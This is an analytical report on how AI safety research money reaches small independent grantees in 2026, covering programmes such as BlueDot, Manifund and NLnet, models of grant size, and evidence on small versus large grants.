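# Distributing AI safety research funding to many small independent grantees

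## Small grants and the people they reach

Some AI safety researchers work alone or in very small teams, outside universities, AI companies and established nonprofits. No institution is responsible for them, and they ask donors for anything from a few hundred dollars to about $150,000. These people and teams are small independent grantees, and those who decide which applicants receive donated money are grantmakers. Several programmes made such grants in 2026, and they differed widely in how they chose recipients and how long they took.

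AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on making AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher finished a master's degree in machine learning last year and has no employer. She wants to test whether a method for detecting when language models lie still works after further training. She needs $30,000, by her estimate, for six months' rent and food, and $4,000 for computing credits (prepaid time on rented processors, or prepaid queries to a company's model). She has no laboratory, finance office or charity number, and nobody would notice if she stopped working in the third month.

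Real requests are similar to hers or smaller. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to enter AI safety, made 77 early grants totalling a little over $50,000. Most paid for computing and model queries, typically a few hundred dollars at a time, according to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) lists the usual needs as conference travel, computing credits and a few months of living costs.

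### Why large funders rarely make grants this small

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field and spends mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up Coefficient's public grant lists for 2025 and finds 232 grants worth $409 million, or about $1.8 million each, from the two funds that cover AI and other global catastrophic risks. Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public, estimates that Coefficient has roughly 75 AI safety staff. To give away the same $409 million in grants of $34,000, they would have to make about 12,000 grants a year, or 160 per staff member instead of the current three. They would still have to read every proposal, check who the applicant is and draw up an agreement, and little of that work shrinks with the size of the grant.

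Brooks says large institutions struggle with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 because they cannot evaluate them cost-effectively. EA Funds, which runs several pooled charitable funds, made a similar point when it launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. It argued that large funders work at a scale where evaluating small grants or replying within weeks is rarely practical. Both were seeking donors for small-grant programmes at the time, so they had an incentive to describe a funding gap.

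Large funders' practices keep them from seeing researchers nobody has heard of. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder whose grants start at $100,000, leaves most proposals unanswered, and the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, as Manifund notes.

Coefficient does make some small grants directly (the smallest it lists is $12,000), and it also funds them through intermediaries. In 2025 it gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. This looks more like a division of labour than neglect, though it means individual applicants depend on there being an intermediary to apply to.

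Applicants' legal status can also prevent them from getting grants. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) required every applicant to have a host organisation that could receive the money, which rules out the researcher in the example, whatever the merits of her plan. One way round such a rule is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) promises this service to individuals whose work counts as charitable. Funding individuals is awkward even for charities set up to do it. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants, closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction around grants to individuals, according to its managers.

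### Grants, loans, salaries, contracts and prizes

The researcher could in principle seek her $34,000 from a bank, but a bank would lend it only if it expected repayment with interest, and her project will earn nothing because she means to publish her results for free. The bank would therefore want collateral, property she would forfeit if she failed to repay. Collateral covers the lender's loss, and the risk of losing a flat, for example, also discourages people from borrowing for projects they privately doubt. In ordinary research funding, the nearest equivalent is a university's signature on the award, since the funder can pursue the university if the money is misused. The researcher has no university to sign for her, and all she could offer as collateral is a laptop and some half-finished code.

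An employer pays a researcher a monthly salary, directs her work, and stops paying if she stops doing it. Most grantmakers don't have the staff to supervise grantees that closely, and don't want to.

Under a contract, a buyer specifies a piece of work and pays on delivery. Some awards called grants work in nearly the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the 2025 terms of its Alignment Project, a fund the institute runs with companies, foundations and other governments. The fund was open to independent teams. It planned to pay monthly in arrears, after receiving reports against milestones, with an advance only in exceptional circumstances. These terms protect the funder, but they also favor applicants who already have some money, because a person with no savings can't easily work for a month before the first payment arrives.

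A prize rewards work that already exists, so the funder doesn't have to guess whether the work will succeed. But the researcher has to finance the work herself, and if the experiment fails she has nothing to show a judge. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, awards both prizes and grants. By the end of September 2026, it had announced $75,000 in prizes for existing work and $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund.

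A grant provides money before the work begins, for an agreed purpose, and the grantee doesn't have to repay it if the work fails. The terms of BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* are close to minimal: a single lump sum, written approval before any material change of plan, and a short report within 60 days of the end. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round in the summer of 2026 whose recipients agreed to post public updates every quarter, but neither they nor BlueDot's grantees are required to get a result.

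### What the grantmaker cannot see

Suppose a funder receives the researcher's proposal alongside one from a man who tried the same experiment in the spring, could not get it to work, and does not mention it. The two proposals look equally good. Economists call this problem adverse selection, where weak applicants know they are weak but the funder does not. Open offers of quick money can make it worse because they attract people whom slower funders have already rejected. Habryka observes that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial.

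Good applicants also lose out when funders cannot examine proposals closely. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that covers many subjects besides AI, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications. The organisers rejected some ideas they thought were great because they could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. Longer application forms would help a little, but would take more work to write and review. According to the *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, the organisers of that earlier scheme kept proposals short to spare both sides this work, but projects that are hard to describe briefly suffered for it.

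Moral hazard begins once the grant is paid, because the funder cannot see how hard or how honestly the grantee works. If the researcher reports in month six that the lie-detection method failed its test, the report could read the same whether they worked for six months or six weeks. This is harder to police in research than in most trades, because a disappointing result can also come from a well-run experiment that was worth funding.

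A grantmaker also has to consider counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. A grant changes very little if a laboratory was about to hire the researcher to run the same experiment, however good the resulting paper, but it changes a lot if she would otherwise have given up on the question. EA Funds worries that applicants who can't secure money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job that matters less. If a grant merely replaces another donor's money, its effect is whatever that donor does with the money saved. The grantmaking.ai terms required grantees to say if they received other funding during the round.

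Hits-based giving means funding many projects in the expectation that a few successes will justify the whole. EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional very large success making up for the rest. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund likens itself to a venture capital firm. Its *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund's team was the first to fund the videos, when other funders doubted the value of popular explanation. The fund chose this example itself, though, and funds don't usually describe their failures. Hits-based giving suits research because nobody can say in advance which odd idea will matter. It also makes grantmakers hard to judge, because someone who expects nineteen grants in twenty to achieve little can't tell from nineteen disappointments whether she took good risks or chose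 badly.

### The programmes in late 2026

In the table, a regrantor is someone who awards a budget from a donor or platform on their own judgement. An evaluator ranks or recommends grants, and funders may then follow that advice. Lightcone Commons relies on evaluators, and its method closely follows the S-Process, which combines several people's priority rankings into one allocation.

Two of the programmes have closed. The grantmaking.ai round ended in July 2026, and nobody has announced another. The UK AI Security Institute had said that the Alignment Project would reopen in the summer of 2026, but in *The Alignment Project* it now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The others were taking applications when last reported, including alignment researcher Leo Gao's $10,000 microgrants, listed in Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, and the awards of up to $200,000 in BlueDot's *Career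 Transition Grants*. Averages are calculated by dividing published totals.

| Programme | Size of grant | Who decides | Time to a decision | State, and who mostly receives the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000; average about $3,200 | BlueDot | About 5 days | Open; individuals and new projects | BlueDot |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000; average about $63,000 | BlueDot | About 2 weeks | Open; individuals | BlueDot |
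| Leo Gao's microgrants | $10,000 | Gao | Not stated | Open in July 2026, after ten grants; mostly technical safety work | Manifund |
| grantmaking.ai round | $5,000–$50,000; average about $30,000 | A small panel, at first three regrantors | About 2 weeks after the priority deadline | Closed; individuals and small projects | Manifund |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000; average about $42,000 per project | Individual regrantors and donors | Can be days | Open; individuals, small teams and some organisations | Manifund |
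| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mainly $25,000–$150,000 | Led by one regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch | About 1 week | Open; five grants by late September | Manifund |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | One full-time head of fund, with advisers | 6–8 weeks, longer at present | Open; meant for individuals and new projects, no grants public by 1 November | Manifund |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Not published | The foundation | First answer within 21 days (target) | Open; individuals and young organisations | Manifund |
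| Lightcone Commons | First-round list not public by 1 November | Funders, who may follow part-time evaluators | About 2 months after the first deadline; monthly rounds planned | Open for a second round; individuals and organisations, split unknown | Habryka |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million; average about £450,000 | Expert panel and co-funders | 8–10 weeks after the deadline, as planned in 2025 | Closed; **mostly institutions** | UK AI Security Institute |

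The last row is included because unaffiliated researchers were eligible, but eligibility did not mean they had a realistic chance of funding. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and made 60 awards. Of the three it chose to describe in detail, one was at a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio and the others were led by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. The table omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where the S-Process began, because its main 2026 round recommended $63 million to 114 organisations.

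The smaller funding sources total about $20 million, roughly a twentieth of Coefficient's $409 million in 2025 and a fiftieth of the $1 billion it has allocated to catastrophic risks for 2026. About $12 million of that total comes from the four grant types in BlueDot's *Grants*, which had paid out that amount by late November 2026, some of it for biosecurity. The rest is the $7 million that donors gave through Manifund from January to October, grantmaking.ai's $1 million and Gao's $100,000. The total may include some double counting because Manifund also handled the grantmaking.ai payouts. But BlueDot has made 1,362 Rapid Grants, nearly six times as many grants as Coefficient made in 2025, with about a hundredth of the money.

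Lightcone Commons could change these proportions. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, more than twice the combined total above. But the only award Manifund could report by 1 November was $275,000 to Manifold Markets, an established prediction-market company, and until the full list appears, outsiders can't tell how much went to people working alone. Larger grants also go through Manifund, a platform built for individuals. One regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney.

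For the researcher with her $34,000 budget, a Career Transition Grant fits best if she is ready to work full-time, and the Transformative AI Fund and the Falcon Fund both make grants of that size. A Rapid Grant or one of Gao's would pay for the computing credits and some of the rent. She will probably have to apply more than once, since the grantmaking.ai round funded only 33 of 581 applications. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, and Habryka has found it close to impossible to pay anyone in India or Russia. If she lived in Bangalore, she could not get money from BlueDot and very probably could not get it from Lightcone Commons.

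## Whether many small grants do more than a few large ones

A donor with $1 million could fund 29 projects like the researcher's, at $34,000 each, or give it all to one laboratory that already has staff, computers and a publication record. People who prefer the 29 projects usually argue that extra money achieves less and less within any one project, that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which projects will succeed, that a few successes produce most of the value, and that large organisations start with small grants, which somebody has to provide.

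### Four claims and their weak points

A researcher's budget can show diminishing returns. Her first $30,000 pays for six months of rent and food, which she needs to run any experiment at all. Another $30,000 might let her repeat the test on several more models, and the $30,000 after that might hire an assistant whom she would have to train. If most projects are like hers, a donor gains by moving money from well-funded projects to unfunded ones. But some research can't start small. *Small science for the win?* (2013), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to small grants, gives the hypothetical example of dividing $13.25 billion among about 3,000 small teams and expecting them to find the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists discovered with one enormous machine. An AI safety experiment that involves training a large model from scratch has the same problem on a smaller scale, since $34,000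 would pay for only part of the training run, which would be useless on its own.

*Small science for the win?* calls grant reviewers notoriously bad at predicting success and argues that funding more projects leaves less to luck. If reviewers could pick out the best projects, a donor could fund only those. But a funder can also judge an established team by its past work, and people who have done good research before will probably do it again. That counts against a researcher with no record, though a small first grant is also the cheapest way for her to build one.

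The claim about hits is weaker than it looks, because spreading the money makes total failure less likely but raises the average number of hits only if returns diminish within projects. Suppose each of the 29 projects has an independent one-in-twenty chance of an important result. The donor then has a 77 percent chance of at least one hit, against 5 percent from a single such project. But the expected number of hits is about 1.5, and a $1 million laboratory that averaged 1.5 hits would do just as well. The 77 percent figure also depends on the chances being independent, which they would not be if all 29 grantees tested the same fashionable idea. *How to turn money into AI safety?* compares small grants to a portfolio of shares, where individually risky investments are fine so long as they are uncorrelated.

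One in twenty may also be too high for people working alone. *How to turn money into AI safety?* argues that most research should happen in organisations, where people get ideas from colleagues, combine skills and share hardware, and that new recruits tend to go wrong without supervision. If isolation cuts the chance of a hit to one in a hundred, the donor has only a 25 percent chance of getting any hit from the 29 projects. A commenter on the post replied that in a field nobody understands well yet, a standard supervisor could do harm by anchoring everyone to one framing of the problem. That is a fair reason to fund unusual research agendas, but a poor one for leaving a beginner alone with a badly designed experiment.

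The question of small grants has become more urgent because many people expect a great deal of money soon. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropy, with much of the early spending going towards a safe transition to advanced AI. Only organisations that can hire people and run projects can use such sums, and there are too few of them. New ones take time to build, so EA Funds wants to make small grants before the large sums arrive. It says that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and that reliable early money would persuade more people to become founders.

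This is more persuasive about when to fund organisations than about how many grants to make. Every large organisation was once small, but a donor can't infer from that how many small grants lead to a large organisation. Founders may also lack things other than money, and EA Funds concedes that good founders are hard to find. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* adds that someone with a budget of $50,000 doesn't hear about great people who should start great organisations, because those organisations would need more money.

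### A model of grant size

A simple model shows how diminishing returns favour small grants while minimum scale favours larger ones. Suppose a grant of s dollars produces research equal to √(s − m), where m is the minimum useful amount. A grant below m produces nothing because the project can't run. The grantmaker also spends c dollars on administration, which varies considerably between programmes. The total cost is s + c, so research per dollar is √(s − m) / (s + c).

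Enlarging the grant raises output per dollar as long as output grows proportionally faster than cost. An extra dollar raises output by a proportion 1/(2(s − m)) and cost by a proportion 1/(s + c). Output per dollar is highest when these are equal, so s + c = 2(s − m) and the best size is s = 2m + c. If m is $10,000 and c is $2,000, the best grant is $22,000. The donor's $1 million then covers 41 grants, which together produce about four and a half times as much as one grant using the same money.

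Making a grant too large loses less research per dollar than making it too small. The researcher's $34,000 still yields 94 percent of the maximum research per dollar, $50,000 yields 84 percent, and $150,000 yields 54 percent. A grant of $12,000 yields only 70 percent, because most of it goes toward reaching the minimum, and $10,000 yields nothing.

The square root is an arbitrary choice, however. It amounts to assuming that doubling the money above the minimum raises output by 41 percent. For a general exponent b between zero and one, where output is (s − m) to the power b, the best size is (m + bc) / (1 − b). With the same m and c, it changes as follows:

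| Exponent b | Extra output from doubling the money above the minimum | Best size of grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | $14,000 |
| 0.5 | 41% | $22,000 |
| 0.75 | 68% | $46,000 |
| 0.9 | 87% | $118,000 |
| 1 or more | 100% or more | As large as possible |

The case for $22,000 grants depends on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for AI safety research. If they diminish slowly enough, the same reasoning favours grants of more than $100,000, and if they don't diminish at all, the donor should give everything to one project.

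The minimum matters just as much and differs from person to person. An employed researcher who wants computing credits for a weekend project may have a minimum close to zero. With the square root, the best grant is then about $2,000, the same as the administrative cost. For a project whose minimum is $100,000, the best grant is about $202,000. The cost of mentoring counts toward c. If a mentor's time adds $10,000 to the cost of each grant, the best size for someone with a $10,000 minimum rises to $32,000, and research per dollar falls by about a quarter, unless the mentoring improves the work.

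Applicants differ in quality, which the comparison so far leaves out. A funder who can rank them accurately will find the fortieth worse than the fourth, which favours fewer and larger grants. If the ranking is mostly noise, the fortieth is likely to be nearly as good as the fourth, so there is less reason to concentrate the money.

### Grant size and output in other fields

Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council has historically given fairly small grants to most of the country's university scientists, which makes its records useful here. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who had grants from 2002. They compared each researcher's funding over four years with four measures of output: papers, citations, citations to the most-cited paper, and the number of papers among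 roughly the top 5 percent in the field. They assumed that output is proportional to funding raised to a power b, so their b means nearly the same thing as the exponent in the table above.

Across the fields and measures, b ran from 0.22 to 1.14. In seven of the twelve combinations it was reliably below one, meaning that output grew less than in proportion to funding. The other five, including citations in all three fields, were consistent with proportional growth. Returns diminished fastest for the most-cited papers, and the authors calculated that two half-size grants produced 20 percent more of these than one full-size grant. Funding explained at most 28 percent of the differences in output between researchers. Those whose grants grew in the next four years did not, on average, become more productive, and the best predictor of researchers' later output was their earlier output. This last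 finding also lends some support to giving a few large grants, since it suggests funders can learn something from a track record.

This may not show that smaller grants work better. *Small science for the win?* argues that hard questions cost more to answer and produce fewer papers, so papers per dollar would fall as grants grew even if every large grant were well spent. But if the council gave larger grants to better scientists, part of the apparent effect of money is due to talent, and returns diminish even faster than they appear to.

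These numbers are hard to apply to independent researchers, mainly because the Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork for scientists who had university jobs, while an independent researcher may have to live on the grant. Output seemed flat below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though Fortin and Currie had too few data to be sure, and even the poorest of these laboratories could keep going. When they left out biologists below that level, the exponent b for the number of papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98, and for chemists it rose from 0.84 to 1.12. They say their conclusion survives the exclusion, but with these exponents the number of papers is close to proportional to funding.

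Later work on concentration mostly points the same way. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) state their finding in their title, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles, examined 92 closely and found that the arguments leaned strongly towards dispersal. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) models how much more science the same researchers would produce if money moved between them. In a version where researchers' own fundraising decisions are the sole limit on the total budget, the budget grows by only about 15 percent, though the authors caution against taking this result too seriously. But the paper holds the number of researchers fixed, and small AI safety grants exist largely to change that number.

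Much better evidence that small grants have an effect comes from American energy companies. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme offers small firms an early-stage award, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, and lets the winners apply for up to $1 million more. Department of Energy officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which should be much alike except that only the higher-ranked firms got the money. The award about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent in an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), and the effect was larger for firms that were short of money.

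In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms and found that the early award raised citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent. Employment rose 19 percent and revenue 15 percent. Young firms gained more, and the effect on patents was 20 percent smaller for each award a firm had already won. The $1 million award doubled citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on employment, wages or revenue.

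The early award's advantage per dollar looks enormous, but its size is uncertain. The US National Academies describe the effect on patents in Howell's 2017 paper as "at least 30 percent", and on that figure the advantage would be much smaller. The effect of the $1 million awards is also hard to measure. Each competition had few applicants, so Howell simply compared winners with losers, which tends to overstate the award's effect. On the other hand, in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell explains that almost 40 percent of early winners never applied for the larger award, and that these were disproportionately firms with venture capital. The larger awards may have done little partly because stronger firms didn't apply.

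Earlier studies of the programme had conflicting results. According to Howell's slides for the National Academies, Lerner (1999) found faster growth only among firms with no previous awards and in regions with plenty of venture capital, while Wallsten (2000) found no effect on employment and concluded that the awards displaced private research spending.

Howell's design is the strongest, and her results support small early grants to newcomers. AI safety funders face a similar question, but the firms she studied could earn patents and attract investors, and applying could occupy one or two employees for two months, which a researcher seeking $34,000 can't spare.

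The US Air Force ran competitions on tightly specified topics alongside an open competition in which firms could propose anything they thought useful. In NBER's summary, Howell reports that winning the open competition made firms more likely to patent, raise venture capital and see the military adopt their technology, while winning a specified-topic award had no measurable effect on any of these. This supports EA Funds' plan to take applications from anyone, since it expects that many of its best grants will be ones it wouldn't have thought to solicit.

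### What became of early Long-Term Future Fund grantees

Evaluations of AI safety grants are few and much rougher. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what recipients had done at least two years after their grants. The 23 grants he assessed averaged about $35,000, almost exactly the researcher's request, but not all were for research, and one supported a community hub in Moscow.

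| Outcome, in Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which he first found disappointing but then thought was possibly right for a fund that takes risks. His table shows that 11 of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or exceeded expectations. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest, and counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 39 percent. Without those five, the rate would be 74 percent if all six grants with very little information went well. They might have, since some grantees he followed up had produced work that was unpublished or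 hard to find.

Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums, and said he was after most of the value in a fraction of the time. He had no comparison group, so he could not check whether the applicants the fund rejected would have done as well, or whether some grantees would have done the same work with other money. Average views of Robert Miles's videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 after a $39,000 grant, but Miles also had income from supporters, and Sempere could not tell whether the viewers went on to become researchers or donors.

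He observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better, which supports the preference for established people. That suggests a sequence in which people work unpaid, show that they can do the work and then get funded. This makes it easier for the funder to choose grantees, but it excludes anyone who can't afford to work unpaid.

The 23 grants are a small sample of the more than 820 that the fund made in its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in all. They also say little about its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head attributes the old fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* likewise declines to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. (Giving What We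 Can advises donors on where to give.)

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* makes the most ambitious claim for a small AI safety grant. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. The project became Timaeus, a research organisation that raised $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn and $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

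Manifund treated Timaeus as though it were a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives 53. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had budgeted in its history.

The 20 percent is a guess, which Manifund calls conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 50 percent the stake would be worth $19 million, and below 14 percent it would be worth less than the $5.2 million. The calculation also implicitly assumes that later donations don't shrink earlier donors' stakes. When a real start-up sells new shares, the existing investors own a smaller part of the company. If donors in each year from 2023 to 2026 had bought a fifth of Timaeus, the later sales would have shrunk the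 2023 stake by almost half, and Manifund's share would be worth about $3.9 million. The calculation also pools all donations in 2023, so a dollar of the first donation counts the same as a dollar from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although the argument is about the value of being first.

The measure would be flawed even with better assumptions. A start-up's valuation is an estimate of future profits, whereas Resolution's $160 million is money that somebody has decided to spend, and if the research turns out badly, a larger grant wastes more. The figure shows that Coefficient came to share the regrantors' opinion of these researchers. That is some evidence of the regrantors' good judgement, but Coefficient could also be wrong.

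Manifund also chose Timaeus as its example after the fact, because of the enormous grant Timaeus later received. Comparing one winner with the whole budget is legitimate under hits-based giving, but it doesn't show that the regrantors chose well. If enough funders make enough early grants, one of them will have backed whichever organisation later becomes the largest. The early awards Howell studied also led to later fundraising, but she could compare the winners with firms that narrowly missed out, and there is no such comparison for Timaeus.

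Richardson, in Manifund's own 2025 review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway. In that case, the grant let Timaeus start several months earlier and gave it some financial security. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, agrees that the grant sped up the start by months and is fairly sure that the public backing also helped win later grants. A few months' head start may be valuable when AI moves this fast, but it is worth much less than 24 percent of everything Timaeus went on to raise, which is the credit Manifund's calculation gives the grant.

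### Manifund's other successes and its poor fits

Manifund reports other successes besides Timaeus. In October 2023 a $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia, which now produces widely used tools for examining the insides of neural networks, got its first funding, $2,500, from Manifund. Joseph Bloom got $25,000 for six months of independent work and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, had been running on $35,000 a year when it got about $38,000. It now has five full-time staff.

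These cases are good evidence that independents can do serious work and that tiny grants can lead to something larger. They don't show how often this happens, and such stories can become exaggerated when retold. For example, Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* says that an $8,000 grant for Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research led Coefficient to "fund the rest". According to Richardson, however, Coefficient gave $5,000, other donors gave $12,000, and Coefficient turned down the polished report for policymakers that was part of the larger plan. The survey got about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's, and Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who paid for it, was not sure it had been a particularly good grant.

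To its credit, Manifund has also published three grants that it thought fitted its programme poorly:

- $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a confidential pilot of a new benchmark. Richardson disliked the secrecy and the size, noted that Epoch already had large funders, and worried that the benchmark might speed up AI development.
- $250,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a publishing platform, from a regrantor who was the center's own executive director, Dan Hendrycks. He disputed its inclusion because the platform had been running for only a couple of weeks.
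- $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management and which Richardson feared was growing faster than its leaders could manage. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, still supports it.

Manifund complained that these three grants went to established organisations that had other funders and didn't need the money, though it did not call the grants bad. It noticed that all three were for $100,000 or more and came from a single, very busy regrantor. This pattern fits the argument for small early grants, but Manifund's list of successes doesn't follow it closely. The list includes $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and had already raised $2 million, and $190,000 from Hendrycks for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

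Manifund has put all its regrants on a public dashboard. It asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to rank them in retrospect, then chose most of its top successes from that ranking. Someone could instead draw 30 of those grants at random, repeat Sempere's exercise, and ask each recipient what they would have done without the money.

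## What can stand in for collateral when the money is a gift

Collateral screens out borrowers who expect to fail, before the bank lends them anything. For example, a man might stand to gain $20,000 if his project succeeds and lose a $10,000 car if it fails. Borrowing makes sense for him only if his chance of success is better than one in three, because below that the expected loss of the car outweighs the expected gain. If he privately puts his chance at one in five, he won't apply, so the bank doesn't need to know his estimate.

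Collateral also punishes default. If the man borrows and then slacks off, lowering his chance of success by 20 percentage points, he loses $4,000 in expected gains and another $2,000 from the higher risk of losing the car. The screening helps with adverse selection, and the threat of losing the collateral helps with moral hazard.

Copying either function of collateral exactly would do harm. The researcher who wants to test a lie-detection method may think a positive result is unlikely, and a funder who believes in hits-based giving would still want her to apply. If she had to forfeit something whenever the method failed, she would have good reason to choose an experiment whose result she already knew, or to report a failure as a success.

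The grantmaker mostly needs to screen out a narrower group, people who don't intend to do the work or who are hiding something that makes the plan hopeless. Punishment is useful only when a grantee didn't do the work or misreported it. So a substitute for collateral should be a light burden on someone who works honestly and finds nothing, and a heavy one on someone who does nothing. Some lenders use joint liability, which makes borrowers answer for one another's repayments, but a researcher working alone has to give the funder some other reason to trust her.

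### The prospect of another grant

A grantee who hopes for a second grant has something to lose by wasting the first. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open-source internet technology, partly with European Commission money, builds this incentive into its rules. According to its *Frequently Asked (and/or Anticipated) Questions*, a first proposal must ask for between €5,000 and €50,000. Grantees who then prove that their approach is feasible and that they can carry it out may apply for more, up to €500,000 in total. Someone who succeeds with a first grant of €50,000 can therefore apply for up to €450,000 more.

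The later grants need to be large. Suppose the researcher could earn $15,000 from other work by neglecting her experiment, and that doing the experiment properly raises her chance of a second grant from 10 to 60 percent. Doing it properly is in her financial interest only if the second grant is worth more than $30,000 to her. Another six-month grant of $30,000 is probably worth less than that, because she would have to work for it and could earn something elsewhere in that time.

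Funders sometimes go back to people who did well. Overte, an open-source software project, announced its first NLnet grant in *We've obtained an NLnet grant!* (2024) and a second in *We've obtained another NLnet grant!* (2025). NLnet's *67 Open Technology Projects awarded NGI grants* (2026) lists Apicula, which makes tools for programmable chips and credits earlier grants for its progress. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten gave $65,000 to Good Ancestors Australia, an AI safety group that grew out of policy work Astral Codex Ten first supported in 2021. These cases don't show that the hope of a second grant made anyone work harder.

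The incentive is weakest for people who don't expect to apply again, such as someone who plans to take a job at an AI company when the money runs out. It also depends on the funder still making grants, and grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund and the grantmaking.ai round can no longer count on going back to the same funder. Renewal that depends on exciting results punishes honest failure, just as collateral would. NLnet's test of whether a person can carry out a plan is better in this respect, because a researcher can pass it with a null result.

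### Payment in stages

NLnet also pays by milestone, with nothing up front for the grantee's time. Applicants don't need to belong to a company or university. They divide the project into tasks and give a deliverable and a price for each. Maolood (2022), in *NLnet funding comes to an end*, describes how this worked for Sourcehut, a service that hosts software projects: the grantee completes a milestone, and NLnet verifies it and then approves the payment. When the milestone is code, NLnet tries to test whether it works as expected.

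NLnet's model agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding*, sets no penalty for failing to finish. The agreement just ends, and the grantee can't claim money for the unfinished tasks. Since a grantee who does no work isn't paid, there is little point in applying without meaning to do the work.

Software suits this method because other people can run it. Research milestones need more careful wording. If the milestone is "Show that the lie detector still works after further training", the researcher is paid only if the detector still works. "Test the detector on three models and publish the code and results" is just as easy to check, and she can meet it whatever she finds. NLnet's template would allow this kind of milestone, since it lets grantees deliver reports.

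The serious drawback is how long grantees can wait to be paid. In autumn 2025 NLnet told applicants to expect four to six months between the deadline and official selection, and it doesn't pay for work done before then. The first payment can come much later. MaDada's *Requests for payment on the NLnet funding* shows a French freedom-of-information project making its first claim six months into the grant, for €800 covering two days' work on one milestone. MaDada could have claimed sooner, since grantees can ask for payment after each milestone, but even grantees who claim promptly need other money to live on until they finish the first one.

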